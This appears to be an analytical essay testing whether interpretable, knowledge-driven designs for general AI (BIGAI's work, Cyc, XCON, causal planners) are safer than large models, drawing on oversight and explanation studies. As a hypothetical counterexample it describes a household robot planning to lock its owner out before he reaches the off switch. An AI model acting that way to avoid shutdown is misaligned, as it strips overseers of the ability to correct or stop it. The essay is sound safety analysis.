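# Are interpretable, knowledge-driven designs for general AI inherently safer than large models?

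## The claim and the research programs behind it

General AI (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The leading American companies are trying to reach it with large models, which are neural networks with billions of learned parameters and very large training sets. Several senior Chinese scientists think this route is wrong. They prefer designs whose structure people specify in advance, with separate parts for perception, memory, goals and planning, or with circuits modelled on the brain. These scientists include Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

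Proponents of interpretable, knowledge-driven designs make two arguments against large models, one about ability and one about safety. The first is that more data and computing power will not by themselves produce general AI. The second is that nobody can see why a large model does what it does, so nobody can be sure of controlling it, whereas people could understand and direct a system with an explicit structure and values of its own. Neither argument supports the other, since large models might reach general AI and be dangerous, or never reach it and be fairly harmless.

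### How a large model comes about

A large language model (LLM) is a large model trained mainly on text. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the current design to 2017, when Google engineers proposed the transformer. A transformer is a network that learns which words in a passage are relevant to which others.

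Developers start with a network whose parameters are random numbers. They cut text into tokens (words or parts of words) and have the network assign a probability to every token that could come next in a passage. An automatic procedure then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real next token more probable. Formally, training minimizes the average of −log p_θ(next token | preceding tokens) over the parameters θ. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text sensibly. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training shifts the parameters toward the kind of answer the raters preferred. This is one of the main tools for alignment, the effort to make a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

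A company may give its raters a rule such as "do not mix bleach and ammonia", or use the rule to generate training examples, but nobody writes it into the network itself. Training instead changes a great many of the network's numbers at once.

That is why researchers call large models opaque. The word can mislead, because developers can print every parameter and replay every calculation. But these numbers don't give them the reasons for a model's behavior. Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out why a system does what it does by examining its insides.

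The complaint also comes from inside the large-model companies. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on "alien minds". According to 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, Pachocki described modern AI as something people grow more than design, and admitted that no laboratory had solved how to monitor and align it. The report compares this to brain science, where researchers know what the parts are and how they connect but still cannot explain how they produce a thought.

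### One household robot, built two ways

Suppose a robot looks after an elderly man's flat, and he asks it to clear the kitchen table. The table holds two dirty cups, an old newspaper and a scuffed plastic box containing his pills for the week.

If a single large model runs the robot, it takes in camera images and the request and outputs movements. Suppose the robot puts the pill box in the bin. To find out why, the engineers can rerun the scene with variations, probe the model's internal activity with whatever interpretability tools they have, or ask the model to explain itself, though its explanation may not match what happened inside. To fix the fault, they will probably train the model on more examples and test whether the behaviour has stopped.

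The other robot has a cognitive architecture, a fixed design that divides a mind into parts and specifies how they interact. Its perception module turns the camera image into statements that two dirty cups and one pill box are on the table. Its memory contains the fact that the owner takes his pills at eight. A causal model, which represents what causes what, lets the robot predict that if it throws the box away, the owner will have no pills at eight and may fall ill. A value system ranks the owner's health above a clear table. The planner uses that ranking to compare the available plans, and the robot takes the cups to the sink and leaves the pill box on the table.

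When this second robot throws the pills away, the engineers know where to look for the cause. Perhaps perception labelled the box "packaging", memory held no entry about the pills, or somebody set the value of tidiness too high. Each of these errors leaves a different trace, and the engineers can correct the faulty entry without disturbing the rest. This is the appeal of knowledge-driven AI, which works from facts and rules that people can read rather than patterns learned from data.

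Real systems usually combine the two robots' designs. The perception module is nearly always a neural network, and a wrong label there causes errors in every later step, however readable those steps are. Even BIGAI, which argues for the contrast between the designs, combines them in its own work. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) introduces ValuePlanner, a design for agents that act without instructions. For example, an agent that values "stewardship" should inspect and tidy its surroundings. ValuePlanner is a neuro-symbolic system, one that joins neural networks to explicit symbols, rules or planners, and it uses an LLM to weigh the agent's values against each other.

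BIGAI also uses household work to test its agents. *TongSIM* (2025) describes the institute's open-source simulator, which has 115 interactive indoor scenes and benchmarks that include basic and advanced household service. In its trials, agents built on reinforcement learning or on multimodal large models did well on particular tasks but were poor at long-range planning, complex spatial reasoning and following social norms. These results show faults in today's learned agents, but they do not establish that an explicit design would do better.

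### The programs

BIGAI opened in 2020 with state backing. An early CSET study of the institute found that it had recruited about 30 top scientists trained at leading American and British research universities, and that it had chosen to avoid very large language models. Its approach, called "small data, big task", is to learn many abilities from few examples, whereas an LLM learns one task, predicting text, from an enormous number. Zhu had told state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", China's Cold War nuclear and space effort. He spent much of his career working on statistical, data-driven methods at American universities before turning against those methods as a route to general AI.

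The institute's showpiece is Tongtong, a virtual girl who looks three or four years old and lives in a simulated home. BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* reprints a feature on her that appeared in the journal *Science* in March 2025. The feature calls Tongtong the world's first general AI agent, but it was produced with support from BIGAI and Peking University, so that description may not be impartial. It also explains Zhu's framework, which describes any agent by its cognitive architecture (C), a set of functions that represent its skills (U), and a set of value functions that supply its motives (V). Each agent is a point in the space (C, U, V), and learning moves it through that space. Zhu often compares LLMs to parrots, which mimic words, and wants agents that are more like crows, which pursue their own goals in the physical world.

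Zhang Bo's program at Tsinghua University is called third-generation AI. Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019) reports that a new research centre for it opened in May 2019. In Zhang's scheme, first-generation AI followed rules that researchers wrote, and could solve well-defined problems but could not learn. Second-generation AI learns from data, but people cannot explain its decisions or foresee its failures, and an imperceptible change to a photograph can make it mistake a sloth for a racing car. Third-generation AI is meant to be safe, reliable and explainable by combining knowledge and data. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) still prescribes a "dual drive" of data and knowledge for LLMs, citing similar problems with robustness and interpretability.

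Zeng Yi runs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Academy's Institute of Automation, and also a centre for AI ethics and governance. His team builds on spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses over time, as neurons do. Hannas and colleagues quote the team's statement that only AI that mirrors the structure and evolution of the human brain can be "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans". Zeng fits the safety argument less neatly than the other two, because a network of spiking units is not obviously easier to read than any other network, and he hopes to make AI safe by other means. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview about AI that would surpass people in every respect, he predicts that learning from human feedback will probably fail for such systems. He wants them to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism of their own, and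 not to depend only on rules that people impose from outside.

Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* counts Zhu among a wider group of Chinese policy figures who warn of hype about LLMs. Hannas and colleagues searched for research on LLMs and general AI by mainly Chinese authors, and picked out 24 papers on LLMs' shortcomings. Almost all of these shortcomings concern ability: weak reasoning, invented facts, poor grasp of the physical world, and cost. Much less research supports the safety half of the case.

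Zhu's position also involves national interest. CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu*, a translated article about an interview he gave in January 2025, reports his argument that describing data, computing power and chips as insurmountable barriers helps keep the United States dominant. His position had not softened by July 2026, when he returned to China's main AI industry conference after seven years away. 晓静 (2026), in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, reported that he warned the country's AI industry not to let "faith in Musk" lead it astray. These views don't make his safety argument wrong, but they do mean that he had reasons apart from safety to reject large models.

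### Zhu's essay on trust

Zhu makes the safety claim most fully in an essay published on the Chinese site ScienceNet on 12 September 2023. Its title question is whether the rapid development of AI must pose a threat. Hannas and colleagues translate its main passages. Zhu attributes public fear of AI to distrust of "big models" and divides trust into two levels: trust in a system's ability and recognition of its values. He gives the second more weight, writing, "The core of trust between people is value identity." He writes that large models lack human cognition, reasoning, emotions and values, and that whether a country can safely use them in important parts of its economy and daily life will depend on whether they can grasp what people value.

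In their place, Zhu proposes an agent that can handle an unlimited range of tasks, including ones nobody defined beforehand, generates its own tasks, and is driven by values, whereas a large model is driven by data. This definition of general AI is stricter than the usual one. CSET's translators note that Chinese writers normally use the term to mean broadly capable AI, without implying that it should work like a human mind. Under Zhu's definition, an AI that only does what people ask would not qualify, however well it performs.

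The phrase "inherently uninterpretable" comes from a list of faults that, in Zhu's view, keep large models from ever becoming general AI. Hannas and colleagues cite the 2023 essay and a July 2024 article in *China Science Daily* as sources for the list. The other faults are a risk of leaking data, the absence of a cognitive architecture, and a lack of causal and mathematical reasoning. By September 2026, 观察者网 could mention in passing AI systems that write difficult programs and overturn mathematical conjectures, so the charge about mathematics no longer stands. Such progress doesn't settle the charge about interpretability, since a model can become far more capable without becoming easier to interpret. But calling large models "inherently" uninterpretable implies that no one can ever succeed in interpreting them, and the quoted passages give no argument for that.

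The essay's account of trust has a gap. Trust is a state of a system's users, while safety is a property of the system itself, so people can trust a system that isn't safe. The old man may recognise his own values in the robot because it talks about his health every morning, but the robot may still be following a different ranking of values. The values he recognises protect him only if they steer the robot's behaviour. Zhu therefore needs a way for people to check which values are inside the robot, and the explicit structure is meant to provide it.

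Zhu made that connection at a 2023 panel on AI safety, according to the *Science* feature. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked how people could keep general AI agents in check. Zhu proposed widening an agent's abilities and values gradually, as engineers first keep a robot in a cage and then extend its permissions. If people can explicitly represent an agent's cognitive architecture and understand how it works, he added, "we will be better equipped to control them." He went further in the abstract for *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, a talk he gave at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. There he promised to show how morality and social norms emerge from the C, U, V framework "as a solution to AGI safety". The two statements are in slight tension, because designers would not have written down the morality that emerges as an agent develops and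 would have to find out afterwards what it was.

### The argument in steps

None of the three scientists sets the argument out formally. Put together from their statements, mainly Zhu's, it runs roughly like this:

1. In a system with an explicit cognitive architecture, people can read what the system knows, what it is aiming at and how it reaches its decisions.
2. The system chooses its actions with a causal model, so people who know the model can predict what it will do, even in situations that nobody has tested.
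3. Built-in values direct the system's choice of goals, and those values agree with what people want.
4. Therefore people can control the system.

The last step of the argument is that large models have none of the features in steps 1 to 3, so people cannot control them in the same way.

Each premise can fail even if the others hold. The second robot's records may be legible but false. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that, in formal checks on an agent's knowledge, a statement that the agent knows p refers to what its knowledge base contains and does not independently guarantee that p is true. An inspector can confirm that the robot has recorded the pill box as empty, but would have to open the box to learn whether it is. Predictions from a causal model likewise depend on whether the model covers the situation. A value can also be badly chosen even if it is explicit and readable.

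The premises also fall short of the conclusion, because being able to read, predict and steer a system by its values doesn't guarantee being able to stop it. The robot's plan could contain the entry "lock the study before the owner reaches the off switch, because a robot that is off cannot hand out pills". This entry is fully readable, and it follows from a correct causal model and a value that the owner shares. He stays in control only if somebody reads the plan in time and the robot then gives way, and steps 1 to 3 guarantee neither. The argument needs a fourth premise, that the system accepts correction. The closest thing to it in Zhu's reply to Russell is his cage, which would work just as well around a large model.

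### How much safer, and from what

"Safer" can be read in three ways. The strongest reading is that explicit designs are inherently safe, meaning that the way they work rules out disaster, whoever builds them and however capable they become. One realistic counterexample would refute this. A more modest reading is that explicit designs are easier to make safe, so the same care makes them safer than it would make a large model of equal ability. Testing this requires comparing the two at equal ability, which is difficult while Tongtong is measured against a child of three or four by its makers. The weakest reading is that explicit designs avoid certain faults that large models have at present, such as inventing facts or changing their answer when a few pixels change. This could be true without affecting whether people keep control of general AI.

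The proponents move between these readings. "A solution to AGI safety" is closest to the boldest. "Better equipped to control them" fits the modest one, and the claim is conditional. Zhang's 2019 statement that AI for safety-critical uses needs to be more comprehensible and more robust goes little further than the weakest.

The kind of danger varies too. The simplest is unreliable output, as when the robot misreads a label and hands over the wrong pills. Unwanted content is output that the owner, the company or the state does not want, whether or not it is true. For example, the robot might teach a visiting grandchild to swear, or answer a question about a forbidden political subject. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct the system, as with the locked study. A remedy for one of these dangers may do nothing for the others; a rule base that blocks every forbidden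 subject, for example, does not help anyone reach the off switch.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, which makes it easy to treat these dangers as one. Translators must choose one word or keep both, as ChinAI does in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean protection from accidents, hackers, political instability or AI that escapes human control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) judges parts of the state's idea of safety to be unsafe by the standards of freer societies. It also points out that the Cyberspace Administration of China, which has led on AI controls and standards, sits under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department.

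Hannas and colleagues infer that the state might back research like Zhu's because large models are hard to censor from above when nobody can see how they work, whereas an AI with the right values inside would stay within bounds that the Party finds comfortable. They draw this inference in a report urging Washington to watch Chinese AI more closely, and the passages they quote from Zhu's essay are only about the economy and people's livelihood. But the inference does show that the word "controllable" is ambiguous about who has control. If explicit values do make a system easier to direct, they do so for whoever writes them, and the old man in the flat may have had no say in them.

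## Readable rules and decisions: what an overseer can check

The argument's first premise is that people can read what an explicit system knows and how it reaches its decisions. Rule-based programs are a good test of this because every fact and rule in them is a line of text, and some grew very large over years of use in companies.

### From facts to an action and back

A rule-based system keeps two stores, one for facts about the current situation and one for rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The program looks for rules whose conditions all match the facts, picks one, carries out its action and starts again. When several rules match, it chooses between them using a fixed tie-breaking procedure. Most actions add or delete facts, so they affect which rules match next.

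Suppose the household robot has these two rules:

- Rule 12: If an item is packaging and it is empty, mark it as rubbish.
- Rule 31: If the task is to clear a surface and an item on it is rubbish, put the item in the bin.

A box containing an old man's pills is on the table. The camera module records it as packaging, and an old entry in memory lists it as empty. Rule 12 uses these two recorded facts to mark the box as "rubbish", and Rule 31 then sends it to the bin because of that mark. The program writes a trace, a log of every rule it applied and the facts each one used. An engineer reads the trace backwards from Rule 31 to Rule 12 and the two facts it relied on, one of which, that the box was empty, was false.

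She can correct the false entry or add a condition to Rule 12 that excludes medicine containers. Before she saves the change, she can search for every other rule that uses the mark "rubbish" and rerun last week's decisions to see which ones change.

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) did this kind of repair on an industrial scale with XCON, an expert system, meaning a program that applies specialist knowledge to a narrow job. XCON took a customer's order for a VAX computer, added any missing parts and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that three earlier attempts had failed, partly because ordinary programming made it hard to see how the pieces of the program interacted. With XCON, a DEC team sorted each reported problem by its cause, which could be a wrong description of a component,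 a wrong rule, a missing rule, bad input, or confusion by the person reporting it. A particular person was responsible for fixing each of the first four. XCON eventually configured over 97 percent of orders for the VAX-11. Readable rules can help people find and repair faults, at least in a program with one narrow job.

But a single rule can leave a reader unsure what the program will do next. UT Austin's teaching page *OPS-5 Rules* has an invented rule in XCON's style. If the goal is to give a cabinet a power supply, and the cabinet's electrical current and free space are above certain values, the rule adds a particular model and reduces the free space by 7. It then replaces that goal with a new one, the power cord. This replacement only directs the program to its next step, and to learn what that step is, a reader has to find the other rules that apply to the new goal.

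### The case from Cyc

Computer scientist Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down human common sense by hand in formal logic. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) use Cyc to argue that an AI people can trust must be able to recount its reasoning. Someone who keeps asking "why is that?" should eventually reach basic facts, each with a known source. They also want everyone an AI affects to be able to inspect its current ethical principles.

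They illustrate the method by asking whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program has rules of thumb such as "people love their children", "taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". It assumes that the person is not smiling, then combines the rules two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. The assumption must therefore be false, and the chain of steps is the explanation.

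The logic is sound, but people do not always love their children, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. Cyc finds arguments on both sides of many questions and has further rules for choosing between them. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc infers that a Spaniard in Vitoria probably speaks Basque, because the more specific argument takes precedence. An overseer who disagrees can therefore dispute a fact, a rule or the way Cyc weighed the arguments.

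Traces like these have practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which Cyc was to pick suitable patients for clinical studies and give its reasons for each choice. A doctor can check those reasons against the patient's file before anyone acts on the choice. Lenat and Marcus are mostly concerned with cases like this, where a system gives an answer and a person decides what to do with it. They complain that LLMs invent references and make silly mistakes, and they want to combine LLMs with systems like Cyc, which Lenat had an obvious interest in promoting. They say little about agents that act on their own conclusions.

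### Hu's formula

A more recent proposal does cover action. Hu (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describes a cognitive architecture called Weight-Calculatism. Hu, a student of artificial intelligence at Tongji University in Shanghai, wants every decision to come from one readable calculation. The basic version is

Weight = Benefit × Probability,

where benefit is gain minus loss. Any benefit can be broken down further, along the chain of events that leads to it, until it reaches a short list of basic values with fixed "initial weights", such as survival, knowledge and avoiding harm. The full formula is

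Weight of an action = Σ (initial weight × relevance),

where the relevance of a value is how strongly the action affects it. The system takes the action with the highest weight.

In one of Hu's examples, a hungry agent has to decide whether to eat an apple. Hu gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Relieving hunger has an initial weight of 10, and eating the apple relieves most of the hunger, so the relevance is 0.8. Keeping food in reserve has an initial weight of 4, and eating the apple uses up half the reserve, so the relevance is −0.5. The weight of eating is 10 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.5 = 6. If not eating has a weight of 0, the agent eats.

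An overseer can use this to predict how a new setting would change the agent's behavior, as well as explain one decision. Since 10 × 0.8 is 8, the agent will stop eating apples once the initial weight of the reserve goes above 16. This is close to the best readability can offer, because anyone can work out the threshold before changing the setting, without running a test in which an agent starves.

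Hu tested the idea on a scenario in which a hungry scholar in a burning building can save either scientific notes or canned food. The notes scored 20.80 and the food 0.80, and the program listed the paths behind each total, including the scholar's higher risk of death. Someone who thinks survival should count for more can see which number to dispute. But the test shows only that the program adds up the weights Hu gave it, not that the notes really matter that much to civilization.

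The relevances also change, because Hu's system permanently strengthens the links that led to an action when that action turns out better than expected. An audit of the initial weights would therefore not settle what the agent does months later, even if nobody had edited those weights by hand. Hu also suggests using LLMs to fill in much of the detailed knowledge, so some of the readable links would come from models that are themselves hard to interpret. Hu describes the architecture as still at a conceptual stage.

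### What happens when the rules pile up

Both examples so far fit on a page, but suppose the robot has 200 rules. Rule 44 turns off all sounds while the owner is asleep, and Rule 87 rings a bell at eight in the evening, when his pills are due. Both rules are sensible, and neither refers to the other. But if he dozes off at half past seven, Rule 44 silences the bell and he gets no reminder.

A person who reads the rules one at a time will probably miss this. A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 200 rules have 19,900 pairs that might interact, and more than 1.3 million groups of three. Most of these are harmless, but someone has to find the ones that aren't.

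XCON's rules were all readable, but eventually no one person knew them all. It had about 750 rules when DEC tested the first prototype in 1980. By 1986, after more than 50 person-years of work, it had about 3,500, according to Bobrow and colleagues, who judged the upkeep costly but well worth the money. A year later, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) put the total at 6,200. Around half of the rules changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it had become harder to change, and DEC was writing its successor in a new language to make maintenance easier. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) adds that XCON's product knowledge was too complex for any one person to maintain, so DEC split the rules into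 modules and its staff specialized.

Cyc is far bigger. Lenat reported in *CYC* (1995) that a person-century of effort had produced about a million handmade axioms. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus put the total at tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years. Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) gives about 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million, and concludes that the project failed to produce general AI. A full-time reader would need about 250 years to read that many assertions at one a minute. The reader would still not have seen the conclusions that follow from the assertions, and Cyc could derive tens of billions of those in a single step of reasoning.

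A footnote by Lenat shows how long a fault can go unnoticed even in a system its makers can read. Cyc had a general theorem prover as a last resort for hard questions. The team eventually noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and timed out, and when they looked further back, they found that this had been happening for decades. They switched the prover off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. The fault was harmless, but it was in a central part of the system, and the team found it by noticing what the program did.

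Outsiders are less able to check a closed system, since a regulator can't use a trace they aren't allowed to see. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to Lenat and Marcus's aims, points out that Cyc is proprietary and complex, and suggests that so few researchers may have adopted it because it is closed.

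Designers can also reduce the number of rules by moving detail into other parts of the system. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) compares two programs that play the video game Seaquest. The older one has 16 rules and checks 23.56 conditions per decision on average. The newer one, NEXUS, has two to four rules and makes about three checks, because neural networks handle the low-level control. The paper acknowledges that the rule counts exclude those networks. NEXUS's strategy is therefore easier to read, but its rules cover less of what the player does.

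### Do people catch more errors when they can see inside?

The best-known experiments on this question are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021). The researchers ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula, which used either two features of the apartment or eight. Some saw how the formula worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were identical in every group for nearly all of the apartments, so any difference between groups came from how the researchers presented the formula.

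In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were clearly better at guessing its predictions, which supports the case for readability. But they were no more likely to follow the formula on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped them.

Participants then saw a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula badly overpriced. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they encountered the model, and the difference disappeared.

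The researchers suspected that the visible numbers distracted people from noticing that the apartment was odd, so in the fourth experiment they warned half of the participants that its combination of rooms was unusual. People with the transparent model again did worse without the warning, but there was no significant difference between the groups when the warning was shown. The harm therefore seems to come from information overload, and a short warning can largely remove it.

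The participants were laypeople using one small formula, and professional auditors might do better. The researchers, for example, could see how much weight the formula gave to bathrooms, so they knew it would go wrong on apartments with too many of them and designed the trap around that flaw. Transparency helped them because they could study the model at leisure, even though it hampered the participants, who were judging a single case. Advocates of readable AI would do well to claim that transparency helps people study a model, and to stop assuming that it helps them judge individual cases.

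Newer studies have mostly had similar results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) had 280 people predict bicycle rentals, with the option of using a model. Seeing the model's logic didn't significantly change how many people used it (64 percent against 60 percent) or how accurate they were. Letting people adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles raised use from 51 to 74 percent and reduced their errors. The sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit from transparency, and people's willingness to use a model doesn't show how well they would oversee it.

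Rules are not always the easiest explanations to understand. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people explanations of a small neural network as decision rules, numerical weights or both. Weights helped more with judging wine and rules more with judging mushrooms, but people found rules harder to remember and apply once they could no longer see them. In every format, people were better at predicting a result than at working out what change would alter it, which is what an overseer has to do to repair a system.

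Explanations can also mislead people who are checking an AI's work. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters labelled items, some with an AI's help and some without. When the AI was wrong, showing raters its evidence, reasoning and verdict roughly halved their odds of answering correctly, compared with raters who had no help. Showing the verdict alone had no significant effect, and neither did help that left the verdict out. A logical trace may be less persuasive than an AI's written case for its own answer, but the finding is a reason not to assume that more explanation improves checking.

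### Readable, understood, controllable

A system is readable in principle if someone with access and enough time could follow its contents. It is understood in practice if the people responsible for it can predict what it will do in the cases that matter. It is controllable if they can change what it does before it causes harm. Proponents of interpretable designs often treat readability as if it guaranteed understanding and control.

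People can sometimes understand a system without reading it. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,250 people saw social media feeds sorted by 25 different algorithms, without being told how any of them worked. Participants could predict even algorithms that ran on an LLM, if the algorithm applied a single familiar idea roughly as they would. They could not predict some very simple algorithms, including ones that only counted words. But knowing how a program sorts ordinary posts is little help in predicting what a capable agent would do in a rare and dangerous situation, where an overseer most needs to look inside.

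DEC kept control of XCON although no one person could maintain all of its rules. XCON produced a list of parts and some diagrams, and people at DEC decided what to do with them. The reverse case is the robot that locks the study before its owner can reach the off switch. Its plan may be short and clear enough for him to understand, but he can't get to the switch to stop it.

Checking a trace also takes time. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long within seconds, and a person who needs five seconds per step would take more than eight minutes to read one. If the robot waits for approval, it will clear tables very slowly. If it doesn't, the overseer can only read the trace after the fact. The trace is still useful for preventing another accident, unless the first is so severe that nobody is left who could act on it.

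### Leaving the reading to other programs

The proponents have a good reply to much of this. If knowledge is explicit, other programs can audit it, so people don't have to do all the reading. A computer can check 19,900 pairs of rules almost instantly and list every pair in which one rule turns off something that another turns on, which would have caught the silent pill reminder.

When someone adds an assertion to Cyc, a program flags existing knowledge that seems to contradict it. Wright and colleagues describe stricter checking in PROSE, an AT&T system that configured telephone equipment. PROSE kept its knowledge in a language that allowed contradictions to be detected automatically, often before anyone ran the program. Engineers and business staff could follow the entries with a little help. Wright and colleagues credit the automatic checks with making the knowledge easier to maintain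 and the results better. This is the strongest practical evidence that explicit design helps with oversight, because PROSE was in daily use and some of its products changed about as quickly as the DEC products that had made XCON so hard to maintain.

An auditing program still checks only what somebody has asked it to check. It can report that Rules 44 and 87 conflict, but it can't work out whether sleep or medicine should come first unless a person has already decided. The rule that led to the pill box being thrown away didn't contradict any other rule. To catch it, an auditor would need a further requirement, such as "never discard anything the owner will need", and correct facts about what he needs.

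The more a language can express, the harder it is for programs to check. AT&T's language couldn't express "not" and had only a limited form of "or", which kept checking fast and mattered little for telephone equipment. Lenat and Marcus argue that a general AI needs a much more expressive language, one that can represent what people believe, want and fear, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. They think there is probably no fast general method of reasoning in such a language. Cyc instead uses more than 1,100 specialized reasoning programs, which an auditor would also have to check. The kind of agent Zhu wants, which sets its own tasks and understands what people value, would need a language much closer to Cyc's than to AT&T's, so automatic checking would be hardest for the systems whose overseers most need it.

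## Causal models: predicting and limiting what an agent does

Readable rules let an overseer work out why a robot acted. The second premise of the safety argument is that a causal model also lets the overseer predict what the robot will do next, even in situations nobody has tested. This premise depends on the difference between noticing that two things go together and knowing what would happen if somebody changed one of them.

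### Seeing a cabinet open and opening it

Suppose the household robot's model of its owner's mornings has three variables: whether he is in pain, whether the medicine cabinet is open, and whether he skips breakfast. Pain makes him more likely to open the cabinet and to skip breakfast, but opening the cabinet has no effect on whether he eats. He is in pain on 20 percent of mornings, and on those he opens the cabinet 90 percent of the time and skips breakfast 80 percent of the time. On other mornings he does each 10 percent of the time.

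The chance that he will skip breakfast is 58 percent if the robot sees that the cabinet is open and 12 percent if it sees that the cabinet is closed. A program that had learned only this correlation might shut the cabinet to make him eat. But shutting the door doesn't affect the pain, so the chance stays at its overall average, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24 percent, whether the robot opens or shuts the door.

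*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard definition of such a model, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable has a function that computes its value from its direct causes and a chance factor, and the model also includes the probabilities of the chance factors. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. In the example, P(skips | cabinet closed) is 0.12, but P(skips | do(cabinet closed)) is 0.24.

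An overseer who has this model can use it to predict what an action would cause before the robot takes it, but the prediction is only as accurate as the arrows in the model. The owner opens the cabinet to get painkillers, which relieve his pain, yet the three-variable model has no arrow from the cabinet to pain. If the robot considers locking the cabinet to keep things tidy, the model predicts no harm, even when the calculation is done correctly, although the owner would go without his painkillers.

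### From hunger to bananas

BIGAI gives causality a specific place in its design. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-wrote, proposes a way to test general AI in simulated homes and describes a "value-causality-behavior chain". Its example is a monkey that wants bananas. Hunger, a value, generates the task of getting bananas to eat. Physical law rules out the most direct method, because the monkey cannot jump two metres into the air. Climbing the tree is still feasible, so the monkey climbs it.

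The paper defines a task as a pair, T = (φ_initial, φ_target), where the first term is a set of possible starting states and the second a set of acceptable end states. An agent's values determine the end states, and it uses causal knowledge to find routes to them. Someone who knows both the values and the causal knowledge can often predict what the agent will do, for example that a hungry monkey under a tall tree will climb it.

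This is a reasonable account of how an agent could choose actions that work, but it explains much less about which of those actions the agent will avoid. Causal knowledge removes plans that would fail, but a harmful plan may succeed. For example, a monkey may find it easier to take a banana from a smaller monkey than to climb for one. Peng and colleagues include social laws as well as natural ones in causality, so the model could predict that the smaller monkey will scream and its mother will attack. But whether the scream counts against the plan depends on the first monkey's values.

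Peng and colleagues seem to accept that the chain is not enough by itself. They say it is essential to design systems, independent of the value-driven agent, that regulate the tasks it generates and constrain its behaviour.

### What "no plan found" proves

Zhu's institute has also built a system, ValuePlanner, that links goals to actions. An LLM proposes a goal, and a conventional planning program called Fast Downward looks for a way to reach it.

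The planner starts with a list of facts, such as "the cup is on the table" and "the right hand is empty", and a list of actions, each with preconditions and effects. To pick up the cup, the agent must be next to it and have a free hand; afterwards the cup is in that hand, which is no longer free. The planner tries sequences of actions, updating the facts after each one, until it reaches a state where the goal is true. If it explores every reachable state and the goal is true in none of them, then no sequence of actions in the model achieves the goal.

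*Bridging Values and Behavior* therefore treats the message "no plan found" as proof that a goal is unreachable from the current state. That holds if the search was exhaustive, but in the experiments the planner had only 15 seconds for each goal, so the message could also mean that it ran out of time. Even an exhaustive search covers only the listed facts and actions. In the paper's own example, the agent cannot learn that a bowl can double as a lid. If the planner is asked to cover a pot when there is no lid in the house, it may report that this is impossible, which is correct given its listed facts and actions, even if a bowl of the right size is available.

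To check for safety, engineers would want to give the planner a harmful goal, such as "the owner is shut out of his study", and hope that it finds no plan. If an exhaustive search found none, that would be a guarantee about the model, and stronger than any number of trial runs. But the guarantee might not hold for the real robot if the model leaves out relevant facts. With no facts about fire, for example, the search would find no plan for burning the house down, even if the robot could do it.

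This design still offers some protection, because an agent that acts only through such a planner cannot deliberately pursue a harm that its model cannot represent. If the model contains no locks, the robot may lock someone out by accident, but it cannot plan to do so. A large model, by contrast, has learned about locks and much else from its training data. But the protection depends on the agent's ignorance, and the proponents want general AI, which requires broad knowledge. *Bridging Values and Behavior* lists as future work a way for the agent to propose, check and add new rules to its own model. Each new rule would let the agent do more, and engineers would have to repeat the search for harmful plans.

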